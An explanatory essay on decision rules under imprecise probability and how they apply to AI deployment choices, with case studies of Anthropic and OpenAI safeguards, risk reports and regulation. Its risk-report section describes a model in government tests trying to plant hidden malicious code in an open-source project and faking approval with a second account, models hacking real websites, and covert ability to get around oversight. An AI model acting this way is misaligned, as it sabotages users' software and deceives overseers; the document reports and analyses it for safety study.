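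The decision theorist Brian Hill makes the amount of caution depend on the stakes. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), a person has several credal sets, one inside another, and is more confident in the larger ones because they exclude fewer probability distributions. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the person must use. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had earlier proposed applying Gamma-maximin only to probability distributions that are reliable enough, and Hill's rule in effect makes that standard of reliability depend on the stakes.

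For example, the experts' best estimate of the probability of danger might be 0.3%. They might be fairly confident that it is between 0.2% and 3%, and very confident only that it is between 0.1% and 8%. Gamma-maximin selects release under the best estimate, restricted release under the middle range, and holding under the widest range. A developer might use the best estimate for a small internal pilot but the widest range for a release to millions of people. Under expected value or ordinary Gamma-maximin, the developer would make the same choice in both cases if every payoff in the pilot were a thousandth of the corresponding payoff in the larger release.

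Many organisations already demand better evidence for bigger decisions, so this rule seems closer to good practice than the others. Someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. A developer could also evade the rule by splitting a large release into many small ones and treating each as a low-stakes decision. To prevent this, the developer would have to assess the stakes of the whole programme.

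### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities is acceptable. The argument uses two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| Bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |

A bookmaker offers a bettor Bet A and, right after the bettor decides, Bet B. The bettor knows this in advance, cares only about money, and will not change their mind about the weather between the two offers. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, and refusing both gives nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational bettor would therefore accept at least one.

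Someone with a precise probability for rain will always accept at least one of the two bets, because Bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60% and Bet B has one if it is above 40%. But suppose the bettor's interval for rain is 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If a rule treats each bet as optional, the bettor may refuse A and then refuse B.

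Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. Under the midpoint rule, the bettor would accept both bets, as if the chance of rain were 45%. But if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it's hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows the bettor's interval to between 60% and 80%, which makes Bet B attractive. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

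The bettor could also refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga compares this person with someone who is offered only Bet B. The two have the same beliefs, care only about money and face the same payoffs from Bet B, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require one to accept it and allow the other to refuse. For similar reasons, he rejects rules that judge whole sequences of choices.

Chandler replies that Elga had not shown that every rule fails. Gamma-maximin passes the test if the bettor expects to choose rationally at the second step and knows that their beliefs will stay the same. Let a be the lowest probability of rain in the set, so that Bet B's worst expected value is 25a − 10. If a is above 40%, this value is positive, so a bettor who refused Bet A would accept Bet B. If a is 40% or less, refusing Bet A has a worst-case value of 0 or less, while accepting it leads to at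 least $5, because the bettor can then add Bet B and guarantee that gain. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the bettor to accept Bet A.

This works only if the bettor looks ahead. With an interval of 10% to 80%, someone who judged each bet separately by its worst case would refuse both. Chandler also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit refusing both bets even when the bettor looks ahead.

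In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted the point about Gamma-maximin but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. He also credited Sarah Moss with showing that the midpoint rule does not always match how someone with precise probabilities would bet, which makes that rule look even worse.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Elga supports his main premise only by asking readers to imagine the case and agree. The premise is convincing for someone who sees both bets coming and cares only about the total. Elga's argument is therefore a good reason to judge related choices together, but a weaker reason to give up credal sets, since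 at least one rule for using them passes the test.

### Refusing free information

The objection in Elga's errata is more serious for AI safety. Because of dilation, a developer who judges options by their worst case can have a reason to avoid a free test.

Suppose the developer knows that the chance of danger is exactly 4%. Restricted release is then the best option, with an expected value of 1.76. The developer can also use the detector from the dilation example, which is right between 40% and 90% of the time, without changing the payoffs. If the detector gives a warning, the chance of danger becomes an interval from 2.7% to 27%. If it doesn't, the interval is 0.5% to 5.9%. The upper end is above 5.7% in both cases, so a developer who follows Gamma-maximin would hold the model either way and get 0. A developer who foresees this would give up as much as 1.76 in expected value to avoid the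 test.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains a similar case by imagining the credal set as a committee. Two urns contain ten marbles each, and half of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how many black marbles are in each urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing which urn the coin selected, every committee member gives black a probability of 50% and accepts the bet, which has an expected value of 1.

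Mrs. Black thinks that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and Mr. White thinks that the second one does. If each were deciding alone, each would like to know which urn the coin selected, because they could then bet only when sure of winning. But they have to decide together by Gamma-maximin. If they learn which urn it is, one of them will expect to lose, so the committee will refuse the bet and get nothing. Both therefore agree that the committee should not find out. A safety board could reach the same conclusion if its members interpret tests differently and any one of them can block a release.

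In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the objection to a much wider group of rules, including models like Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's. A money pump is a series of choices in which someone gives up something they could have kept for free and gains nothing in return. The argument concerns a person who would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life.

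Now suppose this person can learn whether the two claims match, meaning both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on life pays exactly when a bet on heads does, and a bet against life pays exactly when a bet on tails does, so the person has no reason to prefer the coin. If they don't match, these pairings are reversed. A person who then prefers tails to heads should prefer betting on life to betting on heads. Otherwise, they should find betting against life at least as good as betting on tails. In either case, the person now prefers a coin bet that they would have no reason to prefer after learning the answer, whichever it is.

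Elga and Gustafsson then add a small fee to that coin bet, so that after hearing either answer the person would rather switch to the bet on or against life. The person foresees this switch and dislikes it now, so they pay a second small fee to keep the coin bet and avoid hearing the answer. They could have kept the coin bet for only the first fee by declining every offer.

The argument applies to a person who can rank all the options, ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, and foresees their own choices. These are modest assumptions, and the result contradicts Ellsberg's claim that ambiguity aversion would not lead people to throw away utility. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that there are many objections to calling people irrational for being exploitable in this way. One possible defence is to choose a plan at the start and keep to it. In the detector example, a developer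 who committed to a restricted release whatever the verdict would still have an expected value of 1.76, and the test would do no harm.

Elga doubts that a plan could bind a perfectly rational individual who attaches no value to keeping it. But an organisation can have good reason to keep a published plan, because staff and regulators rely on it. A developer that uses a cautious rule should therefore decide in advance which tests to run and how to act on each result, instead of applying the rule again after every test.

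### Rules that give no guidance

Bradley and Steele prefer maximality because it never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits this. Citing earlier work, they add that no other rule for imprecise probabilities does better. But maximality permits every option in the release table, so it doesn't help a developer choose one. Slightly improving one option doesn't help either. If holding were worth 1 instead of 0, all three options would still be permissible.

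Some people go further and conclude from imprecise probabilities that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to another. A 2026 forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, rejects this conclusion because the argument for it depends on probabilities being imprecise.

Supporters of permissive rules can reply that the evidence doesn't settle the choice, and it is better to say so than to invent a reason. A developer can also use the rules to identify what evidence would settle it. In the release table, raising the lower end of the range from 0.1% to 0.5% would exclude full release, because restricted release would then be better across the whole range. Lowering the upper end from 8% to 5% would exclude holding. The developer could look for evidence that might move either end past these points.

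Until such evidence arrives, the choice has to be made on other grounds, and in a company commercial pressure could easily settle it. A developer could choose full release, with an expected value as low as −70.80, and correctly say that the rule permitted it. Isaac Levi's own theory allows further conditions for choosing among E-admissible options, such as avoiding the worst outcome, which would favour holding. A safety policy that uses a permissive rule needs a tie-breaker of this kind, agreed before anyone knows which option it will favour. But a tie-breaker based on worst cases may bring back the reluctance to gather information.

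### Credal machine learning

Computer scientists have started to build such rules into AI systems. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses separate settings for caution about known risk and caution about ignorance. The first, τ, is the share of worst outcomes that the system is designed to improve. At τ = 5%, it uses the average of the worst 5% of losses, called conditional value-at-risk. The second, α, sets how well a probability distribution must fit the data to be in the credal set. The system then applies Gamma-maximin to the worst losses. If both settings are 1, it makes ordinary predictions based on average loss and a single best estimate.

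The release table shows why both settings might matter. If the chance of danger were known to be 0.4%, Gamma-maximin would choose full release, because with only one probability to consider, release has the highest expected value. But suppose the developer averages only the worst 5% of outcomes. A dangerous model accounts for 0.4 of those 5 percentage points, or 8%. The averages are therefore −70.80 for release, −2.48 for restricted release and 0 for holding, the same as if the chance of danger were 8%. The developer would hold the model because of a strong dislike of risk, even though the probability is known.

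Löhr and colleagues' method builds the credal set for a new image by comparing the image with the training images, using a neural network's internal representation. If few training images are similar, the set is wide. They tested the method on pictures of blood cells that they corrupted more and more severely. As the network's accuracy fell, their credal sets grew substantially, while those of rival methods grew only slightly. The method was also slightly better at recognising when images came from unfamiliar datasets. In one comparison it scored 0.931 and the best rival scored 0.918, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

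They then tested the complete system on corrupted pictures of tissue samples. At τ = 1%, 5% and 20%, it matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on the worst losses at every level of corruption. It gave up a little average performance when the corruption was mild.

The clearest test of the two settings was a simulated driving task. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and was better on average than a long, safe detour, but about 27% of drives on it ended in a crash. Each agent learned from a fixed set of records with only a few observations of each hazardous square. An agent that maximised average reward always took the short route. An agent that focused on the worst outcomes but used a single estimate also took it when there were few observations, because if the records contained no crashes on a square, it estimated the chance of a crash there as zero. The agent with a credal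 set always took the detour and never crashed.

If the three squares were equally dangerous, each caused a crash about 10% of the time, so five observations of a square would include no crash 59% of the time. A developer with a short, clean test record could make the same mistake as the agent that used a single estimate. But a Bayesian with a sensible prior would not estimate the risk as zero either, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using raw frequencies than against using precise probabilities. The task also favoured the cautious agent, because there was a safe alternative and the hazard was real.

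### Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Most methods assume that the agent's set of hypotheses includes the true environment or a close approximation. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory of infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot assume this. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected value across a set of hypotheses. It can still use ordinary probabilities for some questions while representing complete ignorance about others.

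The theory has its own updating rule, meant to keep later choices consistent with the original plan. Each hypothesis consists of a weighted probability distribution and a constant. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds the expected value of what it would have received in them to the constant. It therefore takes into account what would have happened under a different observation when it judges its next action.

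In the detector example, suppose there is no warning and the developer considers holding the model. An infra-Bayesian developer would also count the value of the restricted release it would have made after a warning. In the worst case, holding is then worth −3.02, while a restricted release after either verdict is worth 1.76, so the developer keeps to restricted release and has no reason to avoid the test. The drawback is that it would also make a restricted release after a warning, even though the detector might be 90% reliable.

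In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. When they gave the agent a single hypothesis containing ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, because an adversary might have been luring it. The Bayesian agents had a lower worst-case reward, but Aryal and colleagues had given them priors that put all the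 probability on one extreme corner of the range. They note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

A more informative experiment included a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with a prior probability for it. Regret in the table is the expected reward the agent lost compared with an agent that knew the true world.

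| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the dangerous setting as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. The tradeoff was worse performance in the mostly safe setting, where its regret was about 40, roughly 100 times the Bayesian's. An agent that chose the poorer arm every time would have about the same regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent hardly ever used the better arm.

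A Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap without an accurate prior. The largest regrets were about 40 for too much caution in a safe world and 960 for too little in a risky one. On those figures, caution is worthwhile once the probability of a risky world exceeds 40/(40 + 960), or 4%. The agent that did badly started at 1% when the true probability was 99%. An agent that started at 10% would probably have been cautious. The worst-case rule is most useful when nobody can say even roughly whether the probability is above or below such a threshold.

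## Deployment decisions: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer with a threshold policy can choose safeguards without calculating an expected value or a worst case. The developer asks whether a model has a certain dangerous ability, and the policy sets a response to each answer. Tests may show that the model has the ability, rule it out, or be inconclusive. A developer that knows little will usually get inconclusive results, so the policy needs a response to those too.

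### Shown, ruled out or neither

Suppose a developer counts danger as "shown" if the lower probability that the model has the dangerous ability is at least 95%, and as "ruled out" if the upper probability is at most 5%. The figures in the table are invented.

| Evidence about the ability | Lower | Point estimate | Upper | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices succeed with the model's help in repeated trials | 96% | 98% | 99% | Shown |
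| The model fails hard, well-designed tests | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | Ruled out |
| Good tests point both ways | 45% | 50% | 55% | Neither |
| A few weak tests find no sign of the ability | 0.5% | 3% | 30% | Neither |
| No tests, but earlier models rarely had the ability | 0% | 3% | 100% | Neither |

A policy that requires safeguards unless danger is ruled out depends on the upper probability of danger, which Dempster-Shafer theory calls plausibility. It would apply to every model in the table except the one that failed the hard tests. A policy that requires safeguards only once danger is shown depends on the lower probability, called belief, and would apply only to the model in the first row. Danger in the untested model has been neither ruled out nor shown, so the first policy would require safeguards for it and the second would not.

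Using point estimates with the 5% cutoff would change the finding in the last two rows, where a 3% chance of danger would count as ruled out. But a defender of precise probabilities would compare the cost of the safeguards with the harm prevented instead of using that cutoff. If safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 100 when the model is dangerous, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, so 3% is enough. Safeguards are therefore also justified here under ordinary probability, as long as nobody treats 3% as zero.

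Both policies class balanced evidence and missing evidence as "neither", but the difference matters for what the developer does next. The developer could learn a lot from a good test of the untested model, but perhaps little from another test of the model whose good tests already gave conflicting results.

### Claude Opus 4

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's decision to release its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with stronger protections before establishing that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy called for these protections, named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

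Opus 4 clearly did better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and kept evaluating it after release.

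Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. So at that time, Anthropic could still use "cannot rule out" to distinguish between models and between thresholds.

The threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The classifiers read prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic designed them to stop sustained help over weeks, not the leak of a single well-known fact. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid people who reported ways around the classifiers, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to protect them from criminals and other non-state thieves.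 The company said it might return to the older protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need the new ones.

Anthropic gave no probability for any of this. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that no solid real-world statistics exist for quantifying the risk, and that confident estimates of the expected damage were not feasible. The company instead identified the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way.

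A point estimate would probably have led to the same action. Suppose the analysts had put the chance that Opus 4 was past the threshold at 20%. Safeguards that fully prevent the harm would then be worthwhile if the harm were more than five times as bad as the safeguards' drawbacks, and Anthropic expected only moderate extra computing costs and few wrongly blocked requests. Reducing the probability to a yes or no would have been dangerous, because at 20% the likelier answer is that the model is below the threshold, and a decision based on that answer would have omitted the safeguards.

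The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next top model the new protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It did this partly to gain practice. The activation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the company responds to an unclear test.

### OpenAI's "High" classifications and Astra

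OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. As with Opus 4, the company released both systems with extra safeguards.

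Astra was a harder case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The reason was almost the same as before, but a delay withholds the model from everyone, whereas extra safeguards inconvenience some users.

Here a point estimate could have changed the action. Suppose delaying the release loses 1 unit of value but prevents a loss of 1,000 units if the model has the critical ability. The delay is worthwhile if the probability that the model has the ability is above 0.1%. An analyst who estimates 0.5% would delay the release and one who estimates 0.05% would not, and a few months of testing may not show which estimate is closer. A Bayesian who assigns a precise probability of 0.05% could still favour a delay if it gave the company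 time to run informative tests.

### Misalignment in Anthropic's two Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which rate catastrophic risks from all its models in words. The first, *Risk Report: February 2026*, rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model with access to an organisation's systems tampering with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argued that its leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no dangerous long-term goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

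The August report used the broader heading of misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer would find unacceptable. It raised the rating to "low". A post on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the change mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. The institute had removed the usual safeguards from Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and deliberately given it internet access.

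The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious one, the model tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

Ten runs in 122 is fairly good evidence about that challenge. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2, the next run has an 8% to 10% chance of the same kind of behaviour, if it uses the same mix of models. The ten runs are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, since the models were working on a hacking task without their normal safeguards. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published the August report.

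Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concludes that the company raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp, because the incidents were new evidence of what the models would do and also gave people less reason to trust the older evidence. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

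The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, gives another reason to doubt that Anthropic would have noticed dangerous behaviour if it existed. In Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a large review that it began after events at OpenAI.

An analyst with precise probabilities could have raised the rating for the same reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. An analyst who gives the argument a 1% chance of being unsound gets a total of about 0.02%. If the incidents raise the chance that the argument is unsound to 10%, the total rises to about 0.11%, although the argument still supports 1 in 10,000. A point estimate should therefore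 include doubt about the argument as well as the risk the argument implies.

Such doubt matters more because of how the August argument is structured. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Multiplying the chances that the separate claims are wrong would therefore make the argument look far safer than it is. Mowshowitz also notes that the report rates one part of the risk, from misalignment that someone causes deliberately, as "low". The total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, so it is hard to see how the arguments could still support "very low". Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium".

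The new rating had no obvious effect on releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) repeated that the risk was "low rather than very low". A point estimate would not have changed that decision unless the company had also set a limit to compare it with. As Mowshowitz says, there doesn't seem to be a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", so outsiders cannot tell how much the risk rose or how close it is to a level that would stop a release.

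A different rating changed because of a fact Anthropic had missed. The February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", partly because of the classifiers introduced with Opus 4. But according to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not block anything in traffic from the outside companies that supply human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged.

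A later review of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless changed its February rating to "low" in retrospect. An upper probability would have helped in February only if the analysts had considered that a safeguard might not be running. Analysts who assume that every safeguard works can produce a range as wrong as a single number.

### Automated research and METR's review

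The February report also considered whether AI could automate research and development, including AI development. This might speed up progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or leaves people unable to control AI systems with dangerous goals. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all this work.

| Evidence in February | Result for Opus 4.6 |
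|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved about 21 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the standard for replacing an entry-level researcher |
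| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in this |

The first set of tasks had little room left to measure improvement, and the second could no longer rule out the ability it was designed to detect, so the assessment relied heavily on the survey. Respondents judged whether there was more than a 50% chance that, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same unanimous "no" as sixteen who thought it impossible.

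Staff's reasons suggest they were more confident than that. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the background knowledge to set priorities. Anthropic can also reply that automating all of its research is much harder than replacing a beginner, so a model that fails the easier standard must fail the harder one. This is a good argument about Opus 4.6, but the survey reduced each person's credence to a yes or no. Asking for each person's lowest and highest probabilities would have shown how much doubt there was.

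METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate, so in terms of Lohn's triplets, a reader who accepts this finding should move some weight from "no catastrophe" to ignorance, without adding any to "catastrophe". METR later tested Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, and Anthropic's system card describes METR's findings as consistent with a rating of "low".

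In the August report, Anthropic was more open about the weakness of its evidence. Axios quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The rating also rose from "very low" in February to "low", although rud.is describes it as staying at "low".

By August, the threshold was that automation had doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic believed its models had not reached this threshold. CoBench, a new Anthropic test, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company had already solved internally, excluding those that an earlier model solved reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 had scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought a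 model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

The change in the rating for automated research seems to reflect both weaker evidence and more capable models. The loss of confidence is easier to explain, because a test on which many models score near the maximum cannot show how much better the newest one is. CoBench partly fixes this problem, but the 85% mark is a judgement, and if it is wrong by 20 points, Model 2 would be close to the level of concern.

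A point estimate might have made a difference here, but the February report gave none and said that Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a likelihood. In the report, Anthropic promised more comprehensive Risk Reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability. That trigger depends on confidence, so unlike a trigger based only on the best estimate, it can apply even when the estimate stays the same.

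### Safety margins

A developer can also allow for ignorance by acting before a model reaches the threshold. The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, includes such safety margins. Developers who sign it define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and set a margin that must account for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, tests may not reveal everything a model can do, or users may find a way around a filter.

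The code also asks developers to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They can give the estimate as a risk score, a probability distribution or a description in words, among other formats. A developer could therefore comply by giving a point estimate and a margin, without the range needed to judge whether the margin is large enough.

Suppose the highest acceptable chance of harm is 5% and the estimate is 3%. The margin of 2 percentage points is enough if the upper probability is 4% but not if it is 30%. The code's list of uncertainties helps, since each item is a reason to widen the range. But the code sets no general size for the margin, so two developers with the same evidence could choose very different ones.

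An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did include a number, a "6x scaling buffer" meant to leave room for models to grow between rounds of tests. Anthropic acknowledges on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page that its evaluations in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers confidently. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Developers may also lack the knowledge needed to set the size of a margin meant to protect against ignorance.

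### Regulation that developers cannot game

Unlike a developer judging its own models, a regulator also has to deal with developers who know more about the models than it does and may try to exploit the rules. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator who sees only test results can keep out every developer who breaks a rule without losing any who follow it.

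In their framework, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn for each test result. If an AI model fails the requirement, its developer should expect to earn no more than the fee under any licence, and so will stay out. If the model meets the requirement, at least one licence should offer more than the fee on average.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a system exists exactly when the failing distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. The set is convex if any random mixture of two failing distributions also fails. They call this a credal set, although it contains the ways a model can fail rather than a person's probabilities.

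Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of dangerous hacking requests. Model G refuses 98% of the biology requests but only 70% of the hacking requests, and Model H does the reverse, so both fail. But if a developer sends each request to G or H with equal probability, the combined service refuses 84% of each kind and passes.

The regulator cannot write licences that admit this service and exclude both models. Each model produces half of the service's results, so the service's expected earnings are the average of what G and H would earn. If the fee is 100 and a licence is worth 110 to the mixed service, it must be worth at least 110 to G or to H, so at least one of the failing models would also make a profit.

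The regulator can close the gap by treating every mixture of failing models as failing. In this example, with equal numbers of both kinds of request, a model would then have to refuse more than 90% of them on average. This rule excludes G, H and all their mixtures, but also an honest developer whose single model refuses 85% of each kind. Singh and colleagues recognise this drawback.

Users of the mixed service do get 84% refusals, so whether it is cheating depends on the harm a wrong answer can do. If every wrong answer does the same small amount of damage, the average is what matters and the service meets the standard. But if one detailed answer could help someone build a weapon, the average is not enough, because an attacker can keep repeating a request until it reaches the weaker model.

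The result matters for threshold policies because they usually cover several dangers. If a model fails by crossing any one of several thresholds, the set of failing models can easily be non-convex, even if each threshold could be enforced separately. A single average score avoids the problem in the refusal example, so combining test results into one number can make a rule harder to game, but the rule then excludes some models that meet every requirement.

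The theory also assumes that developers respond rationally to expected earnings and, in its simplest form, that they know how their own models behave. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was past the threshold, so a fee could not simply have made it reveal the answer. Rules like these are better suited to failures that a developer can measure and might hide than to dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

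### If no model can be ruled out

Critics of the precautionary approach can argue that "cannot rule out" will eventually apply to every new model. If so, the phrase will no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and a policy based on it will either become a formality or stop all releases.

Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support. In February 2026 it wrote on its policy page that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. That month, its most capable model under the older protections was still Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, and all its more capable models had the stronger protections.

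Better tests could delay the problem. Suppose the upper probability that a model is dangerous is 50%, and that a good test finds the ability in 90% of dangerous models and never in harmless ones. If the test finds nothing, the upper probability falls to about 9%. A second, independent test of the same quality would lower it to about 1%, well below the 5% limit. A saturated test is much less useful. If dangerous models always get a high score and harmless ones get one 95% of the time, a high score raises the upper probability only from 50% to about 51%. If the developer starts from complete ignorance, with an upper probability of 100%, no imperfect test will lower it, because of belief inertia.

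A saturated test can also make a worrying result easy to dismiss. In a test of AI-run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both are fair reasons to distrust the score, but the Opus 4 results were inconclusive too, and Anthropic added protections then. A policy should state in advance what a developer will do after an inconclusive result. Otherwise, the developer can treat one such result as a warning and another as a reason to carry on.

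Sometimes a danger becomes harder to rule out because models are getting closer to posing it. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Sixteen months and several models earlier, the company had been unable to rule out a similar ability in Opus 4. The later judgment doesn't show that Opus 4 had the ability, but by then the company had more than a year of practice with safeguards that it now clearly needed.

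The objection is weakest when the precaution has few drawbacks. If every new model gets a classifier for biological weapons, little is lost when some of them don't need it. Classifiers do have some drawbacks, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless requests. The objection is much stronger when the precaution is to delay or cancel a release, because a developer under commercial pressure will probably rewrite a rule that forbids every release.

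Anthropic changed its approach in 2026. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Unlike a yes-or-no threshold, an overall assessment can account for safeguards and degrees of doubt. It is also harder to enforce, because people are less likely to notice a developer changing a judgement than ignoring a threshold. Mowshowitz already expects developers to find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and would rather they kept to such commitments even then.

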